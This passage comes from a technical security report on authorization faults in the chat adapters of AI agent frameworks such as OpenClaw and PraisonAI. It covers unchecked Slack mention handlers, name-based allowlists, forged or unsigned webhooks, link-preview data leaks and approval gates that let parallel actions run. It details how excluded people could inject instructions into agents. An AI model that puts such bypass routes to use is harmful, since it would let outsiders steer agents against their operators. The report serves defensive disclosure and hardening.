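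The detector flagged five adapters, and all five later had a public vulnerability record, so its reports seem to have been accurate. How many faults it missed is unknown, because nobody has published an independent list of the faults it could have found. For the same reason, the fact that the other detectors reported nothing is weak evidence that there was nothing for them to find. Garabandic told Help Net Security that AgentGG had found more bugs than a competing tool, with about 10 to 20 percent fewer false positives, but that result came from the team's own benchmark, which did not test this pattern.

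OpenClaw's maintainers had searched for related faults too. Change #24907 covered six adapters within weeks of the Telegram repair, which is a good response to a single report. The maintainers apparently missed the places where code used a changeable name to get a stable ID. They also left out Matrix, whose adapter had been repaired earlier that month and needed another repair in May.

Detailed advisories are more useful for this kind of search. The Telegram notice identifies both fields and links to two commits that fix the problem, which is enough to write a detector. The Slack notice from July gives the general cause but doesn't explain where the adapter used the display name. Vague notices make it harder for developers of other frameworks to look for the same mistake. They may also slow down attackers, but only a little, because the code is public.

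### The case for matching names

Names are much easier to use than IDs. An operator knows colleagues' names but has to open each Slack profile to find an ID. A list of names is also easier to review, because anyone in the company can see that "alice" is still listed after leaving last year, while a wrong digit in a Discord ID is almost impossible to spot. A mistyped ID will usually just lock someone out, but an operator who can't read the list may also fail to remove people who should no longer be on it.

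Existing configurations are a stronger reason to keep some support for names. If an upgrade rejects every name, authorized people lose access, perhaps during an incident when they need the agent. Some operators would respond by opening the agent to everyone. OpenClaw's option lets them restore the old behaviour on one channel while they replace the name entries.

The risk of matching senders by name also depends on who can join the platform. In a five-person Slack workspace whose members already share the agent and its files, it adds little risk and can be reasonable. On a public Discord server or an open Matrix network, the same setting can be dangerous because the operator doesn't know who might use an allowed name.

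OpenClaw's maintainers place the responsibility for this choice on the operator. In their security policy, they treat authenticated operators as trusted and don't promise to protect operators who share a gateway but distrust each other. They also exclude reports that complain only that an operator enabled an option whose name starts with "dangerous" or "dangerously", calling such options "explicit break-glass tradeoffs by design". The security audit still lists the name-matching option when it is on, but only at the "info" level.

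This trust model doesn't excuse the faults in the default settings. People who send Slack messages are not gateway operators, and under the Slack advisory an allowlist is a boundary they can cross. Although operators who turned on name matching accepted the risk, those who left it off had good reason to think that names no longer affected the allowlist.

Operators could keep most of the convenience of names without relying on them after setup. OpenClaw could let the operator type a name, look up the account once, ask the operator to confirm it, and save the ID, keeping the name only as a label. Its Teams setup wizard can already convert names to IDs through Microsoft's directory if the operator's credentials allow it. The operator would still have to recognise the right account during setup, but later name changes would not affect who can instruct the agent.

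## Commands, buttons and mentions that skip the message check

An allowlist of only stable IDs still fails if the adapter doesn't check it. Developers often write a separate handler, a function that processes one kind of event, for each of an adapter's entry points: messages, mentions, slash commands, button presses, edits and voice. A check inside the message handler then covers only messages.

### How platforms divide events

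Telegram sends each event as an "update" containing at most one of 25 kinds of content, including new messages, edited messages, reactions and callback queries, which report button presses. Developers can choose which kinds to receive, but by default Telegram sends all except three. Another kind, the guest message, lets people address a bot from a chat it hasn't joined. An adapter with no handler for guest messages can ignore them, but a developer who adds one has to remember to check the allowlist there too.

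Discord sends slash commands, button clicks, dropdown choices and submitted forms as "interactions". An app can receive these over its open connection to Discord or as web requests to a separate address.

Mentions on Slack are easier to get wrong because they closely resemble messages. According to Slack's *app_mention event*, a mention "is not a message like the message.* event types", although an app can treat its contents similarly. The event includes the sender's ID, the text, the channel and the time, so an adapter has the information to check the sender. Slack also sends this event when someone mentions a bot in a channel it hasn't joined and then accepts Slack's offer to invite it.

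### PraisonAI's Slack adapter

PraisonAI's security guide covers allowlists and pairing "across Telegram, Discord, Slack, WhatsApp, and other channels", though one of its tables lists both as "Conceptual". The Slack adapter had working code for both, but only in its message handler.

OSV's *PraisonAI Slack app_mention bypasses configured user/channel authorization* (2026) reproduces both handlers. The message handler ignores events from bots, converts the Slack event into PraisonAI's message format and checks whether the operator has allowed the channel. If the sender isn't an allowed user, it then applies the operator's policy for unknown users, which can refuse them or start pairing. It calls the agent only after these steps.

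The mention handler also ignores bots, but it doesn't check the sender's ID or the channel against the operator's lists. It removes the agent's name from the text and passes the rest to the agent through the conversation manager, along with the sender's ID and the channel. In older releases, the handler called the agent directly. When developers changed that call to go through the conversation manager, they didn't add the missing check before it.

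The person who reported the fault ran the real handlers against a simulated Slack. The test configuration allowed one user and one channel and refused unknown users. The reporter gave both handlers the same event data and counted calls to the agent:

| Sender | Channel | Message handler | Mention handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Not allowed | Dropped | Reached the agent |
| Not allowed | Allowed | Dropped | Reached the agent |
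| Allowed | Not allowed | Dropped | Reached the agent |
| Allowed | Allowed | Reached the agent | Reached the agent |

The last row is a control for the possibility that the message handler dropped the other three events because the simulation was broken, rather than because they failed authorization. Since the event data was the same in both columns, the difference must come from the handlers.

In the third row, a trusted person mentions the agent outside its permitted channel. An operator may restrict the agent to one channel because people in other channels shouldn't read its answers, but the mention handler ignored that restriction too.

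The simulation can't show whether Slack would deliver such events to a real installation, but Slack's documentation makes that clear. Mentioning a bot is the usual way to address it in a busy channel, so the unchecked handler was one of the main ways messages entered the adapter.

The fault affects versions 3.11.0 to 4.6.58. The reporter confirmed it in 17 of those releases and found that version 3.10.24 didn't contain the Slack adapter's file, so the fault was probably there from the adapter's first release. GitLab's notice is dated 18 June 2026.

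The reporter proposed one shared authorization check for every route from Slack to the agent. The mention handler would convert its event into the message format the message handler uses, keeping the sender, channel and thread, and run the same three checks before calling the agent. The proposal also includes regression tests for the four cases above and a test that a mention from an unknown user starts the pairing process.

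The proposed check would run before any message hooks, extra functions that run when a message arrives. In the affected code, even the message handler ran its hooks before checking the user, so a message from an excluded user could trigger them before the adapter dropped it. OSV describes only the reporter's proposal, and the fix in 4.6.59 may differ.

### The same gap in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers fixed similar faults on several platforms between February and May 2026. In the table, an interactive callback is the event a platform sends when someone presses a button or uses a form.

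| Platform | Event | Missing check | Repaired in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Interactive callbacks | Full check of the sender | 2026.2.25 | GitLab |
| Slack | Edits, deletions, thread broadcasts, membership changes | Sender, although the adapter checked the channel | 2026.2.26 | OSV |
| Discord | Slash commands and autocomplete | Allowlist for group direct messages | 2026.3.31 | GitLab |
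| Discord | Voice | Channel's list of permitted members | 2026.3.31 | GitLab |
| Telegram | Interactive callbacks | List of people who may issue commands | 2026.5.6 | Corgea |

Autocomplete is easy to overlook because Discord sends the app an event requesting suggestions while the user is still typing the command.

Some of these handlers contained a check but ran it too late. The Discord adapter accepted voice input before it checked the channel's allowlist. The Telegram adapter could mark a button press as coming from an authorized sender before applying `commands.allowFrom`, the setting that restricts commands. A reviewer who found the allowlist's name in a handler could wrongly conclude that the handler was safe.

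For voice, Cybersecurity Help also describes gaps in how the adapter validated channels, names and outdated roles. The gap in name validation is similar to the problem with text allowlists, which people could bypass by changing their names. An outdated role can let someone keep access after an administrator has removed it.

In other cases, the adapter applied the wrong rule. According to OSV's *Component Interaction Misclassification in Discord Extension* (2026), the Discord adapter treated button presses in group direct messages as one-to-one messages, so it skipped the group policy until version 2026.3.31. OSV also reports that the Feishu adapter, when handling interactive cards, could classify a direct message as a group chat and so skip dmPolicy. Since version 2026.4.20, the adapter determines the chat type before it acts on a card, and asks Feishu's servers if it has no stored record.

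Ordinary text can also skip authorization if the software treats certain phrases specially. Until version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw let unauthorized senders interrupt a session with a stop-like phrase or use the `/models` command to see model and authentication details, according to OSV (2026). A fast route for stopping an agent is sensible, but OpenClaw's didn't check whether the sender was authorized.

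### Differences within and between adapters

Within one adapter, a control can hold for messages but fail for mentions, as in PraisonAI. A control can also hold for one type of event on one adapter but fail for the same type on another. For example, after 25 February OpenClaw checked who pressed a button on Slack but still had gaps for buttons on Telegram.

A reviewer can find differences within an adapter by comparing its handlers, as the person who reported the PraisonAI issue did. Finding differences between adapters requires following one kind of event through all of them, which few people have reason to do. An operator who tests only Slack's buttons, for example, won't know whether Telegram's buttons behave the same way.

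Repairs can also differ between adapters. OpenClaw's February repair for Slack edits and membership changes sends those events through one authorization function, which refuses an edit or deletion if it can't identify the sender. This makes Slack's handlers more consistent with one another, but the function is specific to Slack, so it doesn't change the other adapters.

Fixes for reactions and buttons spread differently. The table lists the versions in which OpenClaw's developers fixed authorization faults for each. A dash means the advisories discussed here don't describe such a fault.

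| Adapter | Reactions | Buttons and cards |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 2026.2.25 | 2026.2.25 |
| Telegram | 2026.2.25 | 2026.3.28, 2026.5.6 |
| Discord | 2026.2.25, 2026.3.11 | 2026.3.28, 2026.3.31 |
| Signal | 2026.2.25 | – |
| Mattermost | – | 2026.3.22 |
| Feishu | – | 2026.3.28, 2026.4.20 |

One release fixed how four adapters handle reactions. The records are OSV's *OpenClaw's Signal reaction-only status events could, in limited cases, be enqueued* (2026), GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack reaction/pin sender-policy consistency issue in non-message ingress* (2026), GitHub's *OpenClaw's Telegram message_reaction authorization bypass allows unauthorized system-event injection* (2026) and, for Discord, an advisory on Corgea. The Signal, Telegram and Discord advisories all credit the same person, who had evidently looked for the same fault on several platforms. The developers were also considering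 other adapters, since the Discord fix tightened Slack "to keep channel behavior consistent".

Even so, the Discord repair was incomplete. The new reaction check covered direct messages, servers and channels, but it left out the lists of permitted members and roles that the adapter applied to ordinary server messages. According to Corgea, version 2026.3.11 added those lists to the reaction check. When a message check has several rules, developers who rebuild it inside another handler can easily miss one.

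Slack's button repair came in the same release as the reaction repairs and was credited to the same reporter, but Mattermost's took almost another month. Mattermost's adapter could run a button's action before it had finished checking the sender. According to OpenClaw's advisory, the repair applies the same sender policy to button presses as to normal messages. Discord's buttons had skipped server and channel rules since version 2026.2.14, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's Discord component interaction ingress skips guild/channel policy enforcement* (2026).

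Going by the dates in the version numbers, the May repair for Telegram callbacks came 70 days after the Slack one. Telegram users got part of the protection in March, when OpenClaw's developers made button presses in direct messages meet the same requirements as messages, including pairing. The May repair dealt with the separate list for commands. OpenClaw's advisory on the March fault names 2026.3.25 as the first repaired version, but OSV's list of releases goes from 2026.3.24 to 2026.3.28, so the table uses 2026.3.28. It does the same for Feishu, where OpenClaw's developers closed a way to bypass pairing through an older card format.

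The 70 days therefore measure how long it took to bring the same kind of event under control on both platforms. They don't mean that the same mistake was in the Telegram code throughout. The delay still matters to an operator who read the Slack advisory in March and assumed that OpenClaw had fixed button handling in general.

### Severity and limits

The fault in PraisonAI has a high CVSS score of 8.3 because it let an excluded person give the agent any instruction. By default, PraisonAI approves "safe" tools automatically and includes tools for files, memory, scheduling and the web. The person still needed to be able to mention the agent in Slack. The reporter didn't claim that the fault compromised Slack, defeated its request signatures or allowed arbitrary code to run by default.

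Many of the OpenClaw faults gave an excluded person limited control. The Slack callback fault let a workspace member add text to an active session, but according to OpenClaw's advisory, it didn't by itself admit outsiders or give anyone greater privileges on the host computer. The Signal fault could insert a line reporting a reaction into the text the model reads, but only if the operator had enabled reaction notifications. A reaction leaves little room for an instruction. However, OpenClaw queued unauthorized Discord reactions as "trusted system events", so the session treated an excluded person's input as coming from a trusted source.

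Several faults affected only where an already authorized person could use the agent. OSV's *Group DM Channel Allowlist Bypass via Discord Slash Commands* (2026) describes the slash-command fault as limited to authorized Discord users and gives it a low severity score of 2.3. OpenClaw's maintainers called it "narrow". VulnCheck's *Access Control Bypass in Discord Voice Manager via Channel Allowlist* also gives a score of 2.3, and the maintainers described the related voice fault as an allowlist bypass "rather than a broader critical auth break".

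These scores are rough. GitLab gives the same slash-command fault 5.4 under an older version of CVSS. The Slack callback fault scores 6.5 on GitLab, but 6.8 or 7.6 on OSV, depending on the version. GitLab gives the May Telegram fault 8.6, partly on the assumption that an attacker needs no existing privileges. That is plausible for a public Telegram bot, whereas the Slack fault required workspace membership. But according to the Telegram advisory, the practical impact depends on the operator's configuration and on whether less trusted people can reach the affected buttons.

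These faults, like name matching, are still faults under OpenClaw's trust model. Even if an operator gives each group of users its own gateway, someone excluded from a gateway may still belong to the Slack workspace and be able to press the agent's buttons.

Operators who can't upgrade immediately can reduce the number of entry points. For the Telegram fault, Corgea's copy of the advisory recommends restricting command buttons to trusted chats. Turning off reaction notifications closes the affected routes on Signal and Telegram. Operators can also turn off features that nobody uses, so that the adapter never receives those events.

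## Missing fields, unsigned requests and absent platform features

A handler can run every check in the right order and still make the wrong decision if the platform hasn't supplied something a check needs. When that happens, the adapter has to refuse the input, permit it or substitute a weaker check.

Developers often make this choice without noticing, because most checks return only true or false, with no value for "unknown". In OpenClaw's Slack adapter, the slash-command handler stored its result in `commandAuthorized`, which started as true. If the operator had opened direct messages to everyone, the handler never calculated the value, so a stranger's command counted as authorized. In February 2026, the OpenClaw commit *fix(slack): gate DM slash command authorization* added the missing calculation and changed the starting value to false, so a path that skips the calculation now fails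 closed.

### Events without a conversation type

An adapter uses an event's channel type to choose between its direct-message and group policies. According to OSV's *GHSA-gp79-m99v-gjmh* (2026), OpenClaw's Mattermost adapter could process an event that lacked a channel type without applying the direct-message policy. The record classifies this as failing open and rates its severity as medium (6.3). OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.5.6. The advisory doesn't explain when Mattermost omits the type, so it is hard to judge how often unauthorized senders got through.

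In April, OpenClaw's shared code already handled missing settings safely, but the Mattermost adapter had to handle fields missing from events on its own. Other parts of that adapter now refuse to proceed when information is missing. OpenClaw's *Mattermost*, a documentation page from July 2026, states that the adapter rejects a slash command if Mattermost's server can't confirm that the command is still registered.

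A field can also contain a value the adapter doesn't expect. Mattermost marks private channels with the code "P", and OpenClaw's *docs* changelog records a fix that made the adapter treat these channels as group chats. If an adapter has no rule for a valid code, that code can have the same effect as a missing one.

Guessing a chat's type from another field is risky if the sender controls that field. OpenClaw omits some sender details from the model's input in direct chats, and it used to recognise some of these chats by special values in the sender's ID. Someone who imitated such a value could make a group message look direct. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog*, version 2026.2.23 relies only on the chat type.

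A safer substitute is to ask the platform, as the Feishu adapter has done since April, but that request can fail too. Slack requires different permissions to look up different types of conversation, so an app that can look up public channels may be unable to look up private ones. According to OpenClaw, a bot mentioned in a group direct message that it hasn't joined can't see the conversation. An adapter therefore needs a rule for failed lookups even when Slack is working normally.

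### An advisory with another fault's description

The title of OSV's *GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv* (2026), an OpenClaw advisory, seems to concern this problem, since it refers to a possible bypass of access groups "if channel type lookup fails". But the text describes forged Telegram webhooks, and the listed fixes are also for Telegram. GCVE's *GHSA-mp5h-m6qj-6292* (2026), published less than three hours earlier, lists the same fixes and reporter.

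OSV imported its text from GitHub's reviewed advisory, so the mismatch didn't start with OSV. The mismatch also reached the CVE system, which assigns standard numbers to vulnerabilities. AISLE's *CVE-2026-28454* links to the advisory and repeats the Telegram description but credits two other people, Petr Simecek and Stanislav Fort. They probably reported a real lookup fault whose description someone later replaced by mistake. The Telegram fault already had its own number, CVE-2026-25474.

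The missing description was probably about Slack. By mid-February, OpenClaw's Slack adapter had a test called "enforces access-group gating when lookup fails for private channels", which closely matches the advisory's title. Developers also write such tests when no one has reported a vulnerability, so the match isn't proof.

This leaves operators without reliable information about the lookup fault. The severity score of 9.8 and the first repaired version, 2026.2.1, both fit the Telegram description. AISLE instead gives 2026.2.2, which may or may not be the version that fixed the lookup. Someone who uses only Slack could reasonably conclude from the advisory that it doesn't apply to them. A researcher who sorts advisories by their descriptions would count the Telegram fault twice and miss the lookup fault.

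### How a signed webhook works

Many platforms sign their webhooks with HMAC, a method that combines a message with a shared secret. Let m be the content to sign, K the secret, and H a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a short value that is impractical to reverse. Then:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ b) ∥ H((K ⊕ a) ∥ m)).

Here a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, ∥ joins them end to end, and K is first adjusted to a standard length. The adapter repeats the computation with its own copy of K and compares the result with the code in the request. Someone who doesn't know K can't produce a matching code, and any change to m makes the old code invalid. But someone could copy a request and send it again with its valid code, so platforms often include the time in m and adapters reject old requests.

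OpenClaw signs the buttons it posts on Mattermost with a secret derived from the bot's access token. Before signing, it sorts the button's fields and removes spaces. A script that signs the same fields must use exactly the same bytes. Python's standard JSON function adds spaces by default, so a script that keeps this default produces a different signature, and OpenClaw rejects the button press.

The code on a Mattermost button proves that someone with the bot's token created the button and that its signed contents haven't changed. It doesn't identify the person who pressed the button, so the adapter applies its sender policies. It also doesn't prove that the request came from the Mattermost server, so the adapter checks the network address too.

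### Telegram, Twilio and Telnyx

OpenClaw accepted unverified requests from three services for different reasons. Twilio and Telnyx are telephone services that OpenClaw supports through an optional voice-call plugin.

| Service | Proof of origin | When OpenClaw skipped the check | Behaviour after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Fixed secret in a request header | No secret configured | Requires a secret |
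| Twilio | Signature | Compatibility option turned on | Always requires a valid signature |
| Telnyx | Ed25519 signature | No public key configured | Requires a key, except in a development mode |

Telegram identifies its requests with a secret instead of a signature. The operator chooses the secret, and Telegram includes it in a header of every request. Telegram's Bot API makes this secret optional, and so did OpenClaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25474* (2026), versions up to 2026.1.30 didn't check the header if the operator had set no secret. Anyone who could reach the webhook address could then impersonate an allowed sender. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25474* (2026) notes that webhook mode is off by default, so the fault affected only operators who had configured that mode.

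OpenClaw's developers made the secret mandatory whenever a webhook address is configured. They also changed the adapter so that it won't start without the secret and, by default, listens only for connections from the same machine.

A fixed secret is still weaker than a signature, because anyone who learns or guesses it can forge any message. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30782* (2026) reports that OpenClaw didn't limit repeated guesses in versions up to 2026.3.24. At 1,000 guesses a second, someone could try a list of 100,000 common words in under two minutes. Eight random characters from the 64 that Telegram permits give about 2.8 × 10^14 possibilities, which would take nearly 9,000 years to try at the same rate. The missing limit therefore mattered mainly to operators who had chosen a common word.

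Telegram's method lets an adapter check the header before reading the rest of the request, but OpenClaw's adapter didn't do so until version 2026.3.13. Before then, according to GitLab's *GHSA-c447-w54g-f55j* (2026), strangers could make it use up memory by sending large requests. OpenClaw's *Changelog* lists a similar fix for Nextcloud Talk under version 2026.2.25, which makes the adapter reject requests with no signature before reading them in full. But an adapter must read a request's content before it can verify a signature that covers that content.

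The Twilio fault came from an option for ngrok, a service that gives a program on a private computer a public web address. Twilio's signature covers the address that Twilio called. Behind ngrok, the plugin checks the signature against a local address instead, so it rejects genuine requests. The option `allowNgrokFreeTierLoopbackBypass` avoided this by accepting requests without a valid signature. According to OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026), since version 2026.2.14 the option instead lets the plugin work out the public address from headers that ngrok adds and use it to check the signature.

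Telnyx signs webhook requests with a private key, and the operator gives OpenClaw the matching public key. OSV's *CVE-2026-26319* (2026) reports that verification could succeed if the operator had not configured a public key. The fix, also in version 2026.2.14, requires the key. Verification is on by default, but developers can still turn it off for local work, which triggers a "loud startup warning" (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw is Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allows Unauthenticated Requests*, 2026).

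### Oversights and underestimated options

The Telnyx fault was probably an oversight. An operator who forgot the key would accept unsigned requests without meaning to, and genuine calls still worked, so nothing drew attention to the mistake.

The Twilio exception was deliberate, since it was off by default and had "bypass" in its name. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw's documentation described it as "less secure" rather than incorrect, and conclude that its developers hadn't fully considered the risk. The word "loopback", which means a connection from the same computer, may have made the option seem safer than it was. ngrok runs on the operator's computer, so requests it forwards from anywhere on the internet reach the plugin as local connections.

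Telegram falls in between. The platform makes the secret optional, so an operator could easily assume that the allowlist works without it.

A test with no key configured would have caught the Telnyx fault. For Twilio, such a test might have confirmed that the option worked as intended, much as OpenClaw's old Telegram test confirmed username matching. OpenClaw's developers needed to reconsider what the Twilio option allowed. Suwansathit and colleagues summarize the webhook repairs as applying HMAC-SHA256 without exceptions, but Telnyx uses Ed25519 and Telegram uses a fixed secret.

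The BlueBubbles adapter had a similar problem because it accepted requests without a password if they seemed to come from the same computer. A reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and forwards them, can make every request look local. OpenClaw's release notes list a fix in version 2026.2.12, and its docs changelog lists another in 2026.2.14. The adapter now requires a password for any forwarded request.

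Proxies usually record the original address in forwarded headers, which the Twilio repair uses. But a sender can forge these headers, and Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes an earlier fault that let requests bypass signature verification in certain proxy setups. Since version 2026.2.3, the plugin has ignored forwarded headers unless the operator marks their source as trusted.

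LINE's developer console tests a webhook by sending an unsigned request with an empty list of events. According to OpenClaw, its LINE adapter has accepted this test request since version 2026.2.14 but still requires signatures for real deliveries. This narrow exception is safe because an empty list contains no message, so a forged test request gives the agent no instructions. *OpenClaw v2026.2.15 Released* (2026) reports that, one release later, the developers made the adapter refuse to start if its token or secret was missing.

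### Link previews

The safety of outgoing messages can also depend on a control that the platform has to provide. When a message contains a link, many chat platforms fetch the linked page to show a preview, such as its title or an image. The request includes the full link, so any private data in the link reaches the outside server even if nobody clicks. Text from a stranger can cause an agent's model to put private data in a link. To prevent this leak, an operator needs a way to turn previews off for the agent's messages.

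In Telegram's Bot API, setting `is_disabled` within the `link_preview_options` field turns off the link preview for one message. Slack's method for posting messages has two settings, `unfurl_links` for pages that are mainly text and `unfurl_media` for images and other media. An adapter has to set both to false, so a developer who finds only one can leave the other type of preview on.

Discord also has a per-message setting for hiding previews, but a developer searching for "preview" or "unfurl" could miss it because Discord calls previews embeds. Its documentation lists `SUPPRESS_EMBEDS` among the flags an app can set when it creates a message. The flag hides every embed, including any the app uses to format its reply. An app can also add the flag later by editing the message, but by then Discord may already have fetched the page.

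All three platforms describe how these settings affect what appears in the chat. They don't promise that their servers will never contact the linked address, for example to scan it for malware. An operator can check by posting a link to a server they control and looking for requests in its log. If a platform fetches the page anyway, the adapter needs a different control, such as removing links to sites the operator hasn't approved.

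Some platforms have no preview setting because they don't need one. On Signal, the sender's app creates the preview, so an adapter can avoid the problem by not creating one.

### Refusing by default

Refusal has a cost whenever the missing information belonged to a legitimate request. Let q be the share of incomplete events that come from people the operator wants to exclude. Let D be the average damage from admitting one of those events, and F the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better on average if:

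qD > (1 − q)F.

If wrongly admitting an event does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the adapter should refuse whenever q is above about 0.1 percent. Past traffic is a poor guide to q, because someone who learns that the adapter admits events without a channel type will try to send them. Even if q was close to zero, it can rise quickly.

The tradeoff can be different for actions that reduce risk, such as stopping the agent. If an adapter can't identify who sent a stop request, obeying it may only interrupt a task, while ignoring it could let a harmful task continue. An adapter can reasonably fail open for stop requests and fail closed for everything else.

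By default, OpenClaw's Mattermost adapter accepts button presses only from the same computer, so if Mattermost runs on another server, the adapter refuses every press until the operator lists that server's address. This default is good for security, but an operator who doesn't understand the error may allow far more addresses than necessary, so refusal works better when the error message names the missing setting.

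The timing of a refusal also affects how much disruption it causes. An adapter can detect a missing secret or public key at startup and refuse to start, so the operator learns about the problem before anyone depends on the agent. It can detect a missing field only when the event arrives. It should then reject that event and log the reason, since a user whose message disappears without explanation can't tell a safety control from a broken connection.

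If a platform never provides what a control needs, the adapter should declare the control unsupported and reject any configuration that turns it on. It should do the same if the only substitute gives a weaker guarantee than the documentation promises, unless the operator explicitly accepts that substitute. OpenClaw's IRC adapter already treats bare nicknames this way, ignoring them unless the operator turns on name matching.

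## Approval prompts, cancellation and timeouts

Sender checks limit who may instruct the agent, but a permitted person can still ask for something harmful, and the model can carry out a harmless request in a harmful way. An approval gate can catch both problems, but only if the software specifies which action each approval covers, who may decide, where the prompt appears, what the agent does while waiting and what happens if nobody answers.

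The chat adapter delivers the approval prompt and returns the operator's answer, but the agent runtime is responsible for pausing the action until that answer arrives. If the runtime doesn't pause it, the action can run before anyone presses Reject, even when the button works.

### How OpenClaw divides the work

Most of OpenClaw's chat adapters need no approval code of their own. According to *चैनल Plugin बनाना*, the Hindi edition of OpenClaw's plugin guide as of June 2026, the core handles the `/approve` command, a shared format for approval buttons and a general fallback for delivering prompts. If a channel needs something more specific, its developer describes it in an `approvalCapability` object.

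Some adapters have native approvals, meaning that they show the prompt with the platform's own buttons or reactions. For these, the work divides as follows:

| Question | OpenClaw's core | Chat adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Which action? | Supplies a shared description of the request | Converts it to the platform's format and keeps the request's ID and type |
| Who may decide? | Applies the adapter's answer | Determines whether this person may approve |
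| Where does the prompt appear? | Filters and routes requests, removes duplicates | Finds the right chat and account, sends the prompt |
| What if nobody answers? | Expires the request | Shows that the request has expired |

The table leaves out what the agent does while it waits, because that depends on the runtime.

The guide lists Slack, Telegram and Matrix as channels with native approvals. These adapters can send a prompt to an approver's direct messages, even if the request began in a group. With the fallback, a person types `/approve` in the chat where the request began, so everyone there may see the proposed command. That can be a problem if the command includes a customer's name or a private file path.

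Native approvals also require the adapter to report more facts correctly. OpenClaw distinguishes approvals for shell commands from approvals for plugin actions, and the Matrix adapter can allow different people to approve each. The adapter must pass on the request type it receives, not guess it from its own records. It must also pass on the bot account, because an operator may run several accounts on one platform with different approval policies. If the adapter reported the wrong account, the core could apply the wrong policy even though its own code was correct.

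Between April and June 2026, OpenClaw's developers also had the core take over notifying the original chat when a prompt goes to someone's direct messages. The core posts this notice only after it learns where the prompt arrived, and the guide tells adapter developers not to send their own. An adapter that posted the notice too early could send people to look for a prompt that never arrived.

### Who may approve

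In OpenClaw, a person may be able to use `/approve` because the operator named them as an approver, or only because they are in the chat where the request began. The second case is called implicit same-chat authorization. If an adapter's own rule permits someone only on that basis, the adapter must mark the result as implicit. Otherwise, the core treats the person as an explicitly authorized approver, a default that adapter developers can easily misunderstand.

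An adapter whose buttons settle approvals directly must also look for the mark before accepting a button press and, if it is there, apply the channel's normal sender check. Otherwise, the typed command and the button would follow different rules, a problem similar to the one with buttons whose handlers skipped sender checks. The guide describes this check as a requirement for developers and doesn't report that any adapter has broken it.

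Upgrades can also disable an adapter's approval rules. OpenClaw's developers have removed an older object, `ChannelPlugin.approvals`, and the core no longer reads approval rules from `plugin.auth`, which now covers only logging in and out. If a third-party adapter still keeps its list of approvers in `plugin.auth`, the list has no effect. The channel's default then determines who can approve requests, so the adapter's developer should test that an excluded person can't approve one after the upgrade.

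When native approvals are disabled, the guide lets an adapter supply a reply that names the exact settings an operator needs to change. If the channel has several named accounts, the reply should give the settings path for the account in use, since changing the general default might not affect that account.

### A confirmation that moved between connectors

An approval also needs to identify the connection through which the action will run. AldiPower's *Security* (2026), a 5 November post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a ChatGPT conversation in which the connection changed partway through. The user had two connectors (ChatGPT's name for its tool adapters) to the same MCP server, which offers tools to AI applications through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. One was a custom connector in developer mode and the other was the published app. Each signed in to the server under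 its own identity, so the server treated them as two separate clients acting for one person.

The user asked for an action that required confirmation. According to the post, ChatGPT then made a follow-up call, without telling the user, through a different connector from the one that had started the process. The call included a one-time confirmation code from the first connector's widget, the small interface an app displays inside the chat.

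This is one user's account of an unusual setup, and the harm was probably small because both connectors led to the same server and the same person's data. If the server accepts a valid code from any of that user's clients, the action can go through under a connector the user never confirmed. If it ties the code to the client that requested it, the call fails safely and the user has to start again.

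Switching connections matters more if they have different permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists several answers to an approval prompt, including denying the action, allowing it once, allowing low-risk actions from then on and always allowing it. A setting applies only to the connected account it was chosen for, so two accounts on the same app can have different settings. A call that moved from an account set to ask every time to one set to "always allow" could therefore skip a prompt. The forum post doesn't describe that outcome.

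A user of the code editor Cursor reported a similar problem in *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*. The user had two machines running MCP servers with identical tools. The chat named one server, but the call ran on the other. If one machine held test data and the other real customer data, a person could approve deleting test files and lose customer files instead.

Approval prompts can also fail closed, meaning that a broken prompt blocks the action instead of letting it run without permission. *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, another developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes an app whose confirmation prompt appeared on the web and on iPhones but not on Android. ChatGPT's Android app blocked the call and showed an error, and for one deletion tool the server had no record of receiving a request. The Dropbox app showed its prompt correctly on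 the same phone.

### What a pause should stop

Even if the right person receives the right prompt, the agent may be doing other things while that person decides. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a study from July, tested whether approval gates, cancellation and timeouts in six open-source frameworks stop what an operator would expect them to stop. Khan writes the expectation as four clauses:

- B1, approval: none of the run's gated actions executes between the pause and the decision.
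- B2, rejection: a rejected action never executes.
- B3, resuming: each action executes at most once.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: after the caller sees that the run has stopped, no further action from it takes effect.

An action counts as executed once the tool can no longer undo it by itself, for example when an email has gone out for delivery. The clauses don't require anyone to answer a prompt, so a request that waits forever satisfies all four. They also assume that the answer came from the operator. In a chat-based agent, the adapter is partly responsible for checking this.

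Khan tested the clauses with small programs that run a fixed, minimal workflow without a language model, so variation in a model's behavior can't cause a failure. Each program uses the framework's real pause, cancel or timeout feature and logs a line when an action would take effect. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running each program.

Suppose a support agent receives the instruction "refund this order and tell the customer". The model returns two tool calls in one turn, a refund and an email saying that the refund is on its way. Only the refund needs approval. The framework starts both calls, and the email goes out while the refund waits. When the operator rejects the refund a minute later, the customer already has an email promising it.

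All five frameworks that have an approval gate before execution let a parallel action run in this way. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

### Beside the gate and behind it

In LangGraph, a framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of connected steps, the cause lies in how the software schedules work. It runs the graph in rounds called supersteps, and all branches that are ready run in the same round. An approval request stops LangGraph from starting another round, but it doesn't stop the current one. Let s(g) be the round containing the approval gate g, and s(x) the round containing action x. Then:

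x runs before the decision if s(x) ≤ s(g), and waits if s(x) > s(g).

Khan checked this rule with 1,000 randomly generated workflows. During the pause, all 577 actions on parallel branches in the gate's round ran. All 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds waited, as did the 363 actions after the gate on its own path.

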